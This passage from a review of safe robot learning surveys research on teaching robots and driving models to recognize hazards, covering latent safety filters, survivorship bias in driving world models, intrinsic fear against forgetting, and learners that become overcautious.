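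In these tests, a program, not a person, generated the near-hazard examples, which were 1,024 states with the agent within a set distance of an obstacle. The results therefore show that such examples can help, but not that people can provide good ones. Labeling by distance also gives the same label to a car creeping past an obstacle and a car racing toward it. A human demonstrator might do better, but would mark where driving becomes uncomfortable, which could be well before a crash becomes unavoidable. Yang and colleagues want demonstrators to get as close to hazards as they can, because a barrier placed too far from the hazard may block every route to the goal.

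### Spilling candy to learn about spills

For some failures, nobody can define a useful distance. In *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis*, Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy (2025) had a robot arm pick up an open bag of Skittles without spilling any. The arm could not see how the candy lay inside the bag, and equations for how the bag and its contents move would be very hard to write.

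The researchers recorded 1,300 runs instead. In 1,000 of them the arm moved at random, in 150 demonstrations it picked up the bag cleanly, and in another 150 it spilled candy on the table. They marked the images that showed a spill. They trained a world model on these runs, using a compressed description of the camera images called a latent state. They then trained a classifier to give each latent state z a margin ℓ(z), which is negative if candy has spilled.

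These labels identify only the failure set. To find the doomed states, Nakamura and colleagues calculate a value for each latent state:

V(z) = min{ ℓ(z), the highest V(next state) that any action can reach }.

V is the lowest margin on the best course still open to the robot. Suppose nothing has spilled and the current margin is 0.8, but the available actions lead to states with values of −0.2, −0.5 and −0.9. Then V is −0.2, and a spill is already unavoidable. The calculation works backward from visible failures, as the learner in the toy spaceship had to, but it runs inside the world model and needs no further spills. The result, which Nakamura and colleagues call a latent safety filter, lets the robot or its human operator act freely until the predicted value of the next state is too low. A separate safety policy then takes over.

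In a simulated task, an arm had to lift a block from between two others without knocking them over. In one recorded failure, the classifier detected the fallen blocks only at step 28, but the calculated value had indicated at step 14 that the fall was already unavoidable. Over 50 trials, the filter reduced the share of trials in which a block fell from 36% to 20% and raised the success rate from 64% to 80%. With an alternative safety critic that used the same world model and a strict threshold, blocks fell in 22% of trials, but the task was left unfinished in 70%.

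To produce an unsafe policy for the real arm, the researchers trained it to imitate people who lifted the bag by its closed end. The opening was sealed during these demonstrations, so nothing could fall out. With the bag open, the policy spilled candy in 73.4% of runs without the filter and 26.4% with it. Three of the four failures with the filter lost a single Skittle. The filter also did not hinder a policy that already handled the bag well. Each condition had only 15 runs, so the exact rates are uncertain, but the improvement is large.

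The filter also prevented spills with Skittles bags of other colors and on a black tablecloth. It failed with two kinds of M&M's, whose bags are stiffer. Nakamura and colleagues suspect that the image encoder recognized the similarity between the bags, but the world model had never learned how a stiffer bag moves.

Gaps in the data can also make the filter overcautious. In a test with a simulated car, the world model's training data contained no right turns, so the filter treated states as doomed if only a right turn could save the car. Too few examples of stiff bags had the opposite effect and left the filter unable to prevent spills. Nakamura and colleagues conclude that such a filter protects only against outcomes its world model can predict, so the model needs some unsafe data.

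### Learning from a crash without copying it

*Learning from Demonstration with Failure Awareness for Safe Robot Navigation*, published in April 2026, describes a robot that crosses cluttered rooms using a laser scanner instead of a map. The robot imitates only successful runs and uses collisions only to estimate how good or bad a situation is. It was trained on 200,000 steps recorded in a simulator, a tenth of them from runs that ended in a collision. No robot had to crash on purpose to collect this data, as the hobby drone did.

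The collisions still influence the policy because they affect how strongly it imitates each successful action. Each of these actions gets a weight of exp(A), where A is the estimated advantage of that action over what the robot would typically do in the same place. Suppose squeezing past a table corner, a near miss that the data count as a success, has an estimated advantage of 1. If records of other robots hitting that corner lower the estimate to −1, the action's weight falls from 2.72 to 0.37.

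In simulation, the robot collided in 10.9% of runs, compared with 12.3% when trained only on successes and 14.8% when trained on successes and collisions without separating their roles. The difference between the first two rates is six or seven collisions in 450 runs, which is smaller than the variation between trials, so it is weak evidence that the collision data helped.

The larger gap between separating and mixing is hard to interpret because the share of collisions also differed. Collisions made up about 10% of the data in the mixed version but only 1.5% of the examples used for value estimates in the separated one, a share the researchers had kept low to prevent excessive caution. On a wheeled and a four-legged robot, only the separated version completed every test route, although there were few routes.

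### Judging accidents that never happened

Recordings contain only what has already happened to someone. Reddy, Dragan and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior*, have a program invent behavior for a person to judge. In their method, ReQueST, the program starts with a generative model, which can produce new situations and predict how they would unfold. It then looks for the imagined course of events τ that maximizes

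J(τ) + λ log p(τ),

where J measures how useful a judgment would be, p is how likely the model considers those events, and λ sets how much realism matters. The person labels each step as good, unsafe or neutral. A reward model learns to predict these labels, and the real agent plans its actions to maximize the predicted reward.

The program seeks out four kinds of behavior:

- behavior that the reward model is unsure about
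- behavior that it rates highly, which can expose mistakes an agent would exploit
- behavior that it rates poorly, which adds examples of danger
- behavior unlike anything the person has judged before

In a simple navigation test, the uncertain cases clustered around the edges of the goal and a trap, so the person answered questions about the boundary while the agent stayed away from it.

In that test, the agent trained from the lower left corner of a square, far from the trap in the upper right. It then had to start from the upper right corner and get around the trap. Two comparison agents, which requested labels only for places they had reached, never learned about the trap and crashed in 75% of test runs. The ReQueST agent never crashed, and its reward model identified every unsafe state. The model initially predicted high rewards in the upper right corner because the known good states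 lay in that direction from the lower left corner. The labels corrected this error before the agent acted on it.

The test was designed to expose the weakness of the comparison agents. When agents were tested from the same corner where they had trained, ReQueST did no better than the others and sometimes did worse. A program stood in for the person, and the researchers wrote the model of the agent's motion by hand. They also set λ to zero, so an imagined agent could jump straight from its starting point to any place on the map, including the trap. They did not expect the method to succeed if every question had to show a physically possible move.

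In a car racing game with camera images, questions made without regard to realism were incomprehensible, so Reddy and colleagues had to start each one from a real image and use only movements that were possible under the learned model. Questions about behavior with low predicted reward were the most valuable in this game because they showed the car leaving the road, which rarely happened in ordinary training.

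ReQueST therefore needs a model that can simulate the hazard. The person's labels teach the agent to recognize danger, but the agent's predictions come from the model. If the delivery robot's model is trained only on dry corridors, it will probably not produce a long slide toward the stairs, so nobody can label one unsafe. Reddy and colleagues trained their racing model on random driving and concede that such exploration may itself enter unsafe states. They argue that one model can serve many later tasks, so the exploration need not be repeated for each, and that safe demonstrations or records of past failures could replace random driving.

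### Borrowed fear and the habits of experts

Many animals learn to fear things by watching others of their kind. *Avoiding Death through Fear Intrinsic Conditioning* (Sanchez, Sahin and colleagues, 2025) imitates this with very few examples. Its agent has to reach a goal along a simulated sidewalk, and stepping into the street ends the episode without penalty. A memory network compares the agent's latest images with 38 short sequences in which three actions bring an agent to the edge of danger and 38 in which it moves elsewhere. If the resemblance to a dangerous sequence exceeds a threshold, the agent receives a negative reward.

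Episodes could last at most 150 steps. Without fear, the agent survived for 115 steps on average. With a threshold of 0.25, which made it fear even a loose resemblance, it survived for 129, and at 0.60 for 135. At 0.95, when only a close match counted, survival fell to 108. An earlier version that compared single images instead of sequences lasted only 61 steps. It received a small penalty almost constantly, so the quickest way to stop the penalties was to walk into the street.

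Longer survival is weak evidence that the agent understood the danger. The agent hardly ever reached the goal at any threshold, and its average reward from the task was at most 0.001, compared with 0.769 for an earlier method that started with an optimal policy. An agent can survive longer by keeping away from the street or just by wandering. Even with the borrowed sequences, the agent still died repeatedly while it learned.

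Because experts tend to avoid danger, a learner can infer from their behavior which states may be dangerous. Papadopoulos and Vouros (2026), in *Learning to maintain safety through expert demonstrations in settings with unknown constraints*, gave their algorithm, SafeQIL, 40 demonstrations of each task by people who never broke a safety rule. The learner could see the task's rewards but not the rules or the penalties for breaking them. It therefore estimated the probability φ that a state was among those the people had visited, and an unfamiliar state brought a penalty of log φ. The penalty is 0.69 points when φ is 50% and 4.6 when it is 1%. SafeQIL also limits the value the learner can assign to an unfamiliar state, using a demonstrated state for comparison, so that the learner does not overestimate it.

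SafeQIL reduced safety costs in four simulated tasks by between 30% and 92% compared with a learner that ignored safety. The smallest reduction was in a task that involved steering around obstacles, where the safety cost fell from 49 to 34 and the reward from 27 to 5. Human demonstrators earned a reward of 11 on that task with no safety costs. In two tasks that involved pressing buttons or pushing objects, SafeQIL's reward was negative. SafeQIL also practiced in the simulator, so it ran into hazards during training, although they were not labeled as hazards.

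People avoid places for many reasons, so avoidance does not always indicate danger. If couriers never enter a supply room, it may be dangerous, or they may have nothing to deliver there. Some other methods look for cases where an expert gave up an easy reward, which suggests a hidden constraint. SafeQIL treats unfamiliar states in general as suspect, which may explain some of its lost reward.

### What people supply and what the learner can miss

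| Approach | What people supply | Danger it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Barrier function (Yang and colleagues) | Safe demonstrations and states close to obstacles | Danger that depends on more than closeness, such as high speed |
| Latent safety filter (Nakamura and colleagues) | Recordings that include failures, with visible failures marked | Objects that move differently from those in the recordings |
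| Failure-aware navigation | Runs sorted into successes and collisions | Hazards that no recorded robot hit |
| ReQueST (Reddy and colleagues) | Judgments of imagined behavior | Hazards that the model cannot depict or the person cannot recognize |
| Fear conditioning (Sanchez and colleagues) | Short sequences that lead toward danger | Danger that looks unlike the examples |
| SafeQIL (Papadopoulos and Vouros) | Safe demonstrations | Dangerous states that resemble safe ones |

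The best approach depends on how much harm a failure would do. The latent safety filter has the most convincing evidence from a real machine, but its designers could spill candy 150 times because each spill was inexpensive. Sending 150 robots down a staircase to get the same kind of data would be too expensive. When a failure could cause severe harm, designers have to rely on past accidents, near misses, or approaches that need no real failures, and the evidence for those approaches comes mostly from small simulations.

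Even excellent records show where danger began for another agent, and it may begin at a different point for the learner, as it would for a heavy drone learning from a light drone's crashes. Records from robots of the same model are much more useful. The failure-aware policy transferred from a simulated wheeled robot to a four-legged one, but the simulated robot never exceeded half a metre per second, and at that speed neither robot would need much room to stop.

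The supply of records is also uneven. According to Li, Cao and colleagues, police reports miss 30% to 40% of minor and injury-free crashes. A near miss usually leaves no record unless a camera or another sensor is running. The designers of a new kind of robot may start with no accident records, only many hours of operation in which nothing went wrong.

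## Can a system that has seen only safe outcomes recognize danger?

Ordinary operation yields large amounts of nominal data, meaning records in which nothing goes wrong. Researchers disagree about whether a system trained only on such data can recognize danger. Some argue that it will expect every dangerous situation to end safely, because all the ones it has seen ended that way. Its errors should therefore be mostly optimistic, even moments before a crash, and examples of failure should correct them. Others argue that a system can recognize danger without such examples by treating anything unfamiliar as dangerous, drawing on general knowledge from earlier training, or calculating consequences from physics.

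### Why more safe records do not help

Suppose delivery robots brake late on a wet landing 1,000 times and fall 100 times. If engineers keep only the runs that ended well, the records contain 900 late stops and no falls, and a model trained on them will estimate the risk of late braking as zero. More data would make the estimate more accurate if failures were merely rare, but because the engineers have removed them, even ten times as many records would give the same estimate.

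*Breaking survivorship bias in driving world models* (2026), a paper from the University of Wisconsin–Madison, describes the same problem in driving data. Crashes are rare, nobody can safely stage them in large numbers on public roads, and the drivers who record the data usually resolve a conflict before it gets worse. As a result, the dangerous encounters in driving logs nearly always end safely.

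Nominal data also rarely show what a different action would have done. Xu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *World Models Dream of Success*, prove a simple result about this. Suppose the robot always takes the same action, π(x), in a given situation x, and let f(x, a) be any predictor of success that uses both the situation and the action. Then the predictor

h(x) = f(x, π(x)),

which ignores the action it is asked about, fits the records equally well. If the delivery robot has always braked three metres from the stairs, its records fit both "braking here stops the robot" and "robots stop near stairs". The two differ only about what happens if the robot doesn't brake. The proof shows that the data allow the wrong lesson, but not that a neural network will learn it.

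### Half a second before impact

The Wisconsin researchers tested whether existing driving models make this kind of error. They chose 100 dashcam recordings in which the car carrying the camera had an accident, and started each prediction about 2.0, 1.5, 1.0 or 0.5 seconds before impact. A model received the image at that moment and the path the car went on to take, but no information about how other road users would move. It generated a short video of what would happen next, and people checked whether the video contained a collision.

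Half a second before impact, two existing world models, Vista and GEM, predicted the collision in 9% and 12% of the scenes. The researchers' own model, the neutral world model, predicted it in 86%.

They also sorted the collision-free videos by how the accident had disappeared. Most often, the car did not follow the path the researchers had specified, for example by stopping early. Another common type was that the other vehicle kept pace with the car or the whole scene froze, so the gap never closed. These two types accounted for nearly two-thirds of the scenes for both models. In the remaining collision-free videos, the other road user changed course or speed, or faded from view. In one recording, a van crossed the car's path and a side collision followed. In Vista's prediction the van vanished, and in GEM's the car stopped. A model that stops the car when the specified path continues has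 ignored the action, which the proof by Xu, Hu and colleagues allows.

The neutral world model began as a general video generator. The researchers trained it on about equal amounts of routine driving footage and footage from a collection of accident videos, which supplied 6,194 crash clips and 1,745 collision-free ones. They also gave extra weight to the parts of the image that contained other road users, because a pedestrian takes up few pixels and errors there would otherwise have little effect on training.

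A model trained on so many crashes might predict them everywhere. On 50 collision-free clips from the accident collection, the neutral model predicted a collision in 8%, compared with 2% for Vista and GEM, so it was not just reacting to the look of accident footage. On 100 clips of routine driving from another dataset, no model predicted a collision in more than 1%. However, the collision-free accident clips came from the earliest part of a recording, so they tested ordinary driving and not near misses. A model that predicted a crash in every close encounter could still do well on both tests.

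The comparison also doesn't isolate the effect of seeing crashes, because the neutral model had trained on other footage from the accident collection and used the extra weighting. Yang, Chitta and colleagues provide a cleaner comparison in *ReSim* (2025). They had made a similar diagnosis a year earlier and added simulated driving in which a program chose speed and steering at random. Without those clips, the same model followed a specified path less accurately, with an error of 1.18 instead of 0.86. But that test used ordinary human driving, so it doesn't measure how well the model predicts crashes.

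### Choosing between driving on and braking

Optimistic predictions are most harmful when a system uses them to choose what to do. In *Breaking survivorship bias in driving world models*, a program predicts a video for each candidate path and gives it the score

S × (weighted average of time margin, progress and comfort).

Every term lies between 0 and 1, and S drops when the video contains a collision, especially an early one. Suppose the average is 0.9 for driving on and 0.6 for braking. If the model predicts that driving on will hit a pedestrian and S drops to 0.1, driving on scores 0.09 and the program brakes. If the model leaves the pedestrian out of its prediction, S stays at 1 and the program drives on.

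The first test used 200 difficult benchmark scenes in which two driving policies proposed different paths and only one succeeded. Choosing between the paths with Vista's predictions gave a driving score of 0.637, while using the neutral model's predictions gave 0.783. Perfect choices would have given 0.959, so the neutral model closed 45% of the gap between Vista's score and the perfect score.

They then moved a pedestrian dummy on a wheeled cart across the path of a research van, sometimes from behind a parked vehicle. The program had to choose whether to drive on or brake at five moments before each crossing and five during it.

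| Model | Right choice before the crossing | Right choice during the crossing |
|---|---|---|
| Vista | 100% | 30% |
| Neutral world model | 90% | 100% |

The neutral model had not trained on any footage from the van. All three of its errors came at the last moment before the dummy began to cross, when the program chose to brake slightly too early. Vista's errors were much more serious because the program chose to keep driving toward a pedestrian.

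This evidence from real cameras is encouraging, but the 30 decisions in each cell of the table come from only six trials. A human drove the van throughout, so the program's choices never affected what happened next, and the researchers counted the human's action as the right one. The program had only two actions to choose from, so always braking would have scored 100% during the crossing and 0% before it. The neutral model took about 23 seconds to generate each video, which is far too slow for driving.

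### Robots that expect to succeed

World models for robot arms have the same problem. In *MiraBench*, Yang, Shen and colleagues (2026) tested 12 versions of world models with actions that ought to fail, such as letting go of an object too early. They found a widespread tendency to predict success anyway, which they call optimism bias and attribute to training mostly on successful demonstrations. Larger models were not reliably better at following actions.

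Xu, Hu and colleagues tried to repair models that other teams had released. They altered the actions in successful demonstrations from some point onward, for instance by loosening the grip, and ran the altered versions to see which failed. On 484 such failures in a simulator, one released model predicted success 79% of the time. More training on its original data barely changed the figure, to 80%, while adding the altered runs, both failed and successful, lowered it to 30%. On a real robot arm that moved a cup, the number of failures for which the model predicted something closer to success fell from 27 to 10 out of 30.

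The simulator model's original data contained some failures, but showing it those more often hardly helped. The type of failure seems to matter. The researchers compared 140 failures from altered demonstrations with 140 that a policy had produced on its own. After training on the altered runs, the model scored successful actions 0.124 higher on average than failing ones. After training on the policy's own failures, the difference was only 0.014. The altered runs may have helped more because they resemble Winston's near misses, in that each is identical to a successful run up to the point of change. But the two sets also differed in the kinds of failure and their timing, so this may not be the whole explanation.

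A model can also predict failure more often without getting better at recognizing it. On another set of tasks, the released model predicted success for only 2.5% of failed runs, but also predicted failure for 99.7% of successful ones.

Zhou and Li give an older and more extreme example in *Safety-Aware Apprenticeship Learning* (2017). In apprenticeship learning, a program infers an expert's goal from demonstrations and then pursues it. Here the expert crossed an eight-by-eight grid with some unsafe cells, and each move had a 20% chance of going in a random direction. The expert's policy had a 24.6% chance of entering an unsafe cell within 64 steps, but the learner received 10,000 demonstrations that all avoided the unsafe cells. It identified the goal but assigned the unsafe cells about the same value as their neighbors, and its policy had an 82.6% chance of entering one.

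A policy that is unsafe in about a quarter of its runs would almost never produce 10,000 safe ones, so the demonstrations must have left out the unsafe runs. When a checking program supplied examples of how the learner's policy could reach unsafe cells, the risk fell to 19.0%, and to 4.2% under a stricter limit. The program could supply these examples only because it already had information about which cells were unsafe.

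### Treating the unfamiliar as unsafe

The strongest evidence for learning from safe outcomes alone comes from systems that respond to uncertainty in their own predictions. *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy, 2025) shows why this is necessary. Its world model was trained on images of a simulated car that never entered a forbidden region. When the model predicted a drive into that region, the car in the prediction entered and then "teleported" to a safe place. A latent safety filter like the one that kept a robot arm from spilling candy would have allowed the drive.

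Their remedy is to count a prediction as a failure when the model knows too little to make it. They train several neural networks to predict the next state. The networks tend to agree about familiar moves and disagree about unfamiliar ones. If u is the amount of disagreement and ε the most that the filter accepts, the filter replaces its usual safety margin ℓ(z) with

min{ ℓ(z), κ(ε − u) },

where κ is a positive constant. Suppose a predicted state looks safe, with a margin of 0.8, but u is 0.7, ε is 0.5 and κ is 1. The new margin is −0.2, so the filter steers away from any action that leads there.

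The researchers set ε using familiar runs that they kept out of training. With 99 such runs and a tolerated false-alarm rate of 5%, ε would be the 95th-smallest disagreement score.

The filter has to check whether the move is familiar, as well as the state it leads to, because the place the car jumps to looks ordinary. In one test, the training data consisted only of 1,000 safe drives. A filter that checked only the predicted state identified 56% of unsafe states, while the one based on disagreement identified 95% and also recognized 93% of safe states as safe. So a system that has seen only safe outcomes can recognize danger, at least in a simple world where the forbidden region is also the one missing from its data.

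In a harder simulated task, a robot arm had to pull out the middle block of a stack without toppling the top one. Each result comes from 1,000 starting positions.

| Filter | Failed | Ran out of time |
|---|---|---|
| None | 41% | 1% |
| Trained with failures, ignores uncertainty | 30% | 1% |
| Trained on successes only, avoids the unfamiliar | 28% | 1% |
| Trained with failures, avoids the unfamiliar | 20% | 8% |

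Seo and colleagues reasonably conclude that successes alone are not enough in complex settings. But the filter trained only on successes did about as well as the one that had failures in its training data but did not account for its uncertainty. Combining training on failures with caution about unfamiliar situations worked best, although the arm then finished fewer attempts in time.

In *Can We Detect Failures Without Failure Data?*, Xu, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) monitor robots with a system that learns what successful runs look like and raises an alarm when the current run differs too much. They report that it detected failures faster and more accurately than earlier methods. One of their tests shows how unfamiliarity differs from danger. A robot that had practiced wiping up spills with white and gray towels was given a green one. It usually had more trouble, but it could still succeed.

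Missed failures are more dangerous than false alarms, and they can occur when a situation looks familiar but is about to go wrong. This monitor's statistical guarantee limits false alarms in ordinary runs, but not missed failures. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) notes that guaranteeing that failures are detected would require data from both successful and unsuccessful runs.

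### General knowledge and known physics

A system may have learned about hazards before its designers give it any safe demonstrations. In *Reinforcing Action Policies by Prophesying*, Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2025) trained a world model on a broad range of robot recordings to teach it what actions generally lead to, then adapted it to new robots, objects and surroundings with a few examples. A model trained this way might learn in the first phase how objects slip and fall, even if the later examples contain no failures, much as a language model may learn about harm from toxic text. But this isn't guaranteed. The released model that predicted success for 79% of failures had also started as a general video model.

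Physics can replace experience more directly. The delivery robot's designers can calculate its stopping distance from its speed and the floor's friction without letting it fall. Qu, Chen and Labi (2026), in *Jev with Foresight*, tested a similarly simple driving rule, which assumes that every other vehicle will keep its current speed and direction. Every half second, a program used the rule to predict whether each available action would lead to a collision within two seconds, and passed the results to a decision model. In a second version, a learned world model made the predictions.

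Over 500 episodes based on recorded freeway traffic, the car collided in 1.8% with the constant-velocity rule, 2.8% with the world model, and 48.2% without either kind of forecast. The gap between the rule and the model is only five collisions (9 and 14), too few to show that the rule was safer. Still, the results show that a rule with no training data can do about as well as a learned model.

The rule also raised false alarms for 17% of safe actions, compared with 10% for the world model. It assumed that a car behind would not slow down, so it often classified braking as dangerous. As a result, the car took 3.4 seconds to respond to a request to stop instead of 1.8. On a simulated roundabout, where vehicles don't travel in straight lines, the rule missed 29% of dangerous actions, compared with 7.5% for the world model.

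This experiment did not test learning from safe outcomes alone, because Qu and colleagues deliberately included mistakes in the world model's training data, along with the simulated result of every available action at each decision. Both versions also received the exact positions of nearby vehicles and a definition of a collision. The rule could replace experience in predicting what would happen, but the system did not have to recognize a vehicle in a camera image or learn that hitting one is bad.

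### Registering harm without avoiding it

If general training teaches robots something about danger, there should be signs of it inside their models. Vo and Phung (2026), in *Beyond Behaviour*, looked for such signs in three models that turn camera images and instructions into robot movements. They used about 1,500 generated videos of robots causing harm at home, for example by dropping a mug or starting a kitchen fire. For each part of a model, they measured how unusual its frame-to-frame changes in internal state were compared with those in calm scenes.

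In the parts that process images and language, these changes peaked when the harm became visible. The parts that generate movements responded less. Because harm usually comes with sudden motion on screen, the researchers also compared frames with similar amounts of motion and visual change. The difference in the image and language parts then shrank to about a third of its original size. One model's language part remained unusually active after the harm appeared, even with further controls.

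Vo and Phung also reconstructed some of the scenes in a simulator to see where each model would first move the robot's gripper. All three models moved it mostly toward the danger in one set of videos, and two of the three did in the other. The instruction was always to "complete the household task", and the harm may often have been at the object the robot was working on, so without a comparison with calm scenes, the movements don't show whether the danger changed anything. The results resemble those of *ReactBench-AD* and those for Alpamayo-1.5, which had evidence of an obstacle but planned to drive into it. However, they are weaker evidence that the models recognized the hazard.

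### Which ability is missing

These systems fail at different stages, so more examples of failure would not help them all equally.

| System | What it had | What was missing |
|---|---|---|
| Vista and GEM, in *Breaking survivorship bias in driving world models* | An image of the scene and the car's path | Predicting the collision |
| Released robot world model (Xu, Hu and colleagues) | The scene and the failing action | Predicting what that action would cause |
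| Filter trained on successes (Seo and colleagues) | A warning that a move was unfamiliar | Predicting whether the move would do harm |
| Apprenticeship learner (Zhou and Li) | Knowledge of how its actions would move it | Recognizing which cells were unsafe |
| Constant-velocity rule (Qu and colleagues) | Exact positions and a definition of a collision | Predicting turns and other drivers' reactions |
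| Robot models (Vo and Phung) | Internal changes when harm appeared | Probably reacting, and possibly recognizing |

When a system can't predict outcomes, the most useful examples show the results of different actions taken from the same situation, though a physical rule can sometimes replace them. The apprenticeship learner needed less, since someone could have marked the unsafe cells on a map without anyone entering them. If a model detects danger but doesn't act on it, designers have to change the part that chooses movements, and more accident footage may not help much with that.

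## Do lessons from hazards last, and do they make the learner too cautious?

A robot that has learned to brake before the stairs may forget the lesson, because once it stops falling it also stops collecting examples of falls. It may also learn the lesson too broadly, avoiding the landing altogether and failing to deliver its parcels. Storing more failures protects against forgetting but can make the robot more cautious.

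### The Sisyphean curse

*Combating Reinforcement Learning's Sisyphean Curse with Intrinsic Fear* (Lipton, Azizzadenesheli and colleagues, 2018; first released in 2016) describes forgetting as a loop. The title refers to Sisyphus, who in Greek myth had to push the same boulder uphill forever. The learner is a deep Q-network (DQN), a neural network that estimates the return from each available action. It stores its experience in a replay buffer and trains on random samples from it.

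Early in training, the agent fails often and learns which actions to avoid. Its improved policy then fills the replay buffer with safe experience, which displaces the old failures. Without them, the network's estimates for dangerous states drift as it trains on other data. Eventually the estimated value of a dangerous action rises enough that the agent tries it again, and the failure adds new examples to the buffer. A bigger penalty for failing doesn't prevent this cycle, because the penalty leaves the buffer along with the failures.

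Keeping every experience gives limited protection against forgetting, because early accidents become a tiny share of the data. Suppose the delivery robot falls 100 times early on and then drives safely. After a million steps, falls make up 0.01% of its data, and a training batch of 32 samples contains one only about once in 313 batches. A neural network uses the same parameters for many states, so training on safe driving can change what it learned about falls. An agent that kept a separate table entry for each state would not have this problem, because changing one entry leaves the others alone.

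Lipton and colleagues built a simple game, Adventure Seeker, to show the effect. A player stands on a hill at a position between 0 and 1 and moves 0.01 left or right each turn, plus some random noise. The reward equals the player's position, so it rises toward the right-hand edge, where the player falls off. A good policy moves left when the player is past some point and right otherwise. The DQN soon found such a policy, but then kept switching between it and one that always moved right. The rate of falls leveled off and did not decline with further training.

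Saunders and colleagues traced the persistent catastrophes in Pong to the same problem. Turning off learning cut their protected agent's attempted catastrophes from 0.012 to 0.003 per episode.

### A permanent memory for danger

Lipton and colleagues' remedy, intrinsic fear, adds a second network. This fear model estimates F(s), the probability that state s will lead to a catastrophe within k steps. They call k the fear radius. When the agent fails, the last k states go into a permanent danger buffer and the earlier states of that episode go into a safe buffer. The fear model trains on equal numbers of examples from each, however rare failures have become. Its output lowers the value that the DQN learns to predict:

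target = r + max Q(s′, a′) − λ × F(s′).

Here r is the reward just received, s′ is the next state, and max Q(s′, a′) is the estimated return from the best action there. The fear factor λ sets the size of the penalty. Suppose a move toward the stairs earns 1 point, the estimated return afterward is 10, and λ is 40. The target is 9 if F is 0.05 and −9 if F is 0.5. The agent can therefore learn to turn back without falling again.

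In Adventure Seeker, every agent with a fear model stopped falling within 14 runs. In Cart-Pole, where the agent balances a pole on a moving cart, an ordinary DQN typically failed 4,000 to 5,000 times. The more successful agents with a fear model failed only a few hundred times over millions of steps. Lipton and colleagues also tried replaying catastrophic states more often without a fear model, but it did not help. They suspect the agent needs some notion of a danger zone around the failure. Remembering the failure itself may be of little use if the last chance to avoid it came several steps earlier.

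Lipton and colleagues then compared the fearful agent with an ordinary DQN on three Atari games, counting each lost life as a catastrophe. In Asteroids, the fearful agent lost fewer lives and scored more points. In Freeway, where a chicken crosses a busy road, the ordinary DQN never scored within the time allowed, while the fearful agent learned quickly. In Seaquest, the fearful agent scored more but lost lives about as often. The researchers suggest that it traded lives for points, so a lasting memory of danger does not guarantee that an agent will avoid it.

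They also prove a limit on how much reward an agent can lose because of fear. Suppose rewards lie between 0 and 1 per step, the fear model is accurate, and the best policy is in the danger zone at most a fraction ε of the time. Then the best policy under fear averages at most λ × ε less reward per step than the original best policy. The original policy is still available, and its penalties average at most λ × ε per step, so any policy that replaces it must do at least as well after penalties. With λ at 0.5 and ε at 1%, the loss is at most 0.005 per step.

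The guarantee weakens quickly as the fear gets stronger. With λ at 40 and the same ε, it allows a loss of 0.4 out of a maximum reward of 1. It is also weak for a robot whose only route crosses the landing, because ε is then large. The guarantee limits lost reward but doesn't limit the number of catastrophes. A second theorem shows that the loss from errors in a learned fear model shrinks as its training set grows, but the agent gets the dangerous examples in that set by failing.

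### What later work confirmed and changed

In *Look Before You Leap*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2021) saw the same pattern in simulated robots. An ordinary learner kept causing catastrophes after its performance had stopped improving. Their version of Saunders and colleagues' method, which split the replay buffer into safe and unsafe parts, caused far fewer. They credit the split, but their version also had a Blocker to stop dangerous actions, so the comparison doesn't show how much the split contributed.

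*Safe Reinforcement Learning with Receding-Horizon Safety Critic and Differentiable Action Shields* also draws a fixed share of each training batch from stored failures. It softens intrinsic fear's sharp cutoff at k steps by giving an unsafe example less weight the earlier it comes before the failure. Earlier examples are less reliable because the agent might still have avoided the failure. If the weight drops by 10% per step, an example from ten steps before a fall counts about 35% as much as one from the moment of the fall.

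A robot may also forget because its body or surroundings change. In *Safe Continual Reinforcement Learning in Non-stationary Environments* (2026), Coursey, Diaz-Gonzalez and colleagues made a simulated running robot obey a speed limit while it lost or regained a leg every million steps. *On the Design of Safe Continual RL Methods* (2025), from the same laboratory, had found that a standard safe-learning algorithm forgot earlier conditions more than one designed to retain old skills by protecting important parameters. Combining the two approaches reduced forgetting, but Coursey and colleagues conclude that existing methods generally fail to prevent forgetting and obey safety limits at the same time. Their agents knew when conditions had changed and had to obey the limit only on average, so real hazards could be harder to handle.

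### When early failures stop exploration

Failures early in training can also teach an agent to do almost nothing. In *Safety Representations for Safer Policy Learning*, Mani, Mai and colleagues (2025) trained a DQN to cross a small grid-shaped island without stepping into the water. After some early penalties, it rated nearly every move as bad, even moves far from the water. It ended up going back and forth between two or three squares near the start until time ran out, so it avoided the water but rarely reached the goal.

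An agent that was given its distance from the nearest water learned to rate squares by the water as risky and squares further inland as good. It explored more of the island and found the best policy. The agent without this information had the same kinds of experience but did not learn which features of its situation made a penalty likely.

Real agents seldom receive such a measurement, so Mani and colleagues have them learn one. After each episode, the training program labels every state with the number of steps left before the agent reached an unsafe state. If the agent never reached one, the label is the longest period the model covers. A neural network learns to predict the distribution of these labels, and the agent receives the predicted distribution as an extra part of its state.

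A distribution over when failure might happen is more informative than a single probability of failure. Suppose one state has a 10% chance of failure on the next step and another has a 10% chance of failure in about 20 steps. The total probability is the same, but the agent has time to react only in the second state. In one comparison, a standard safe-learning algorithm improved when the distribution was added, but not when the expected likelihood of failure was added.

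The researchers tested the method on four simulated tasks. With one widely used algorithm, a robot hand learning to turn a pen dropped it 4,797 times during training instead of 6,667, and its final return rose from 4,154 to 7,176. In a driving task, the success rate rose from 9% to 47% while the total safety cost fell by about a quarter. Results varied a lot between the five training runs, but the method also helped other algorithms. This is good evidence that better information about danger can make an agent both safer and bolder. The method still allows thousands of failures, so it is better suited to simulation than to settings where failures can do real damage.

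The method also fails to recognize some states from which failure is unavoidable. Mani and colleagues give the example of a long one-way track that ends in an unsafe state. The model rates the start of the track as safe because failure is many steps away.

### A safe set that shrinks to nothing

Caution in the island test came from too many early penalties, but too few early successes can also cause it. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Minimal Supervision*, Quessy, Richardson and East (2025) trained agents to estimate a safe set from some demonstrations that reached a goal and others that deliberately broke the rules. The agents then practiced on their own, staying within the estimated set and updating it as they went.

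In a task of steering a point around a block, agents with fewer than 125 demonstrations earned no reward. Their first policies were too unreliable to reach the goal, and each unsuccessful episode shrank the estimated safe set. After 50 updates, one agent expected every move to be unsafe and stayed where it had started, so it could not collect evidence to correct the mistake. This is the opposite of the Sisyphean curse, in which the agent at least goes back and relearns what it forgot.

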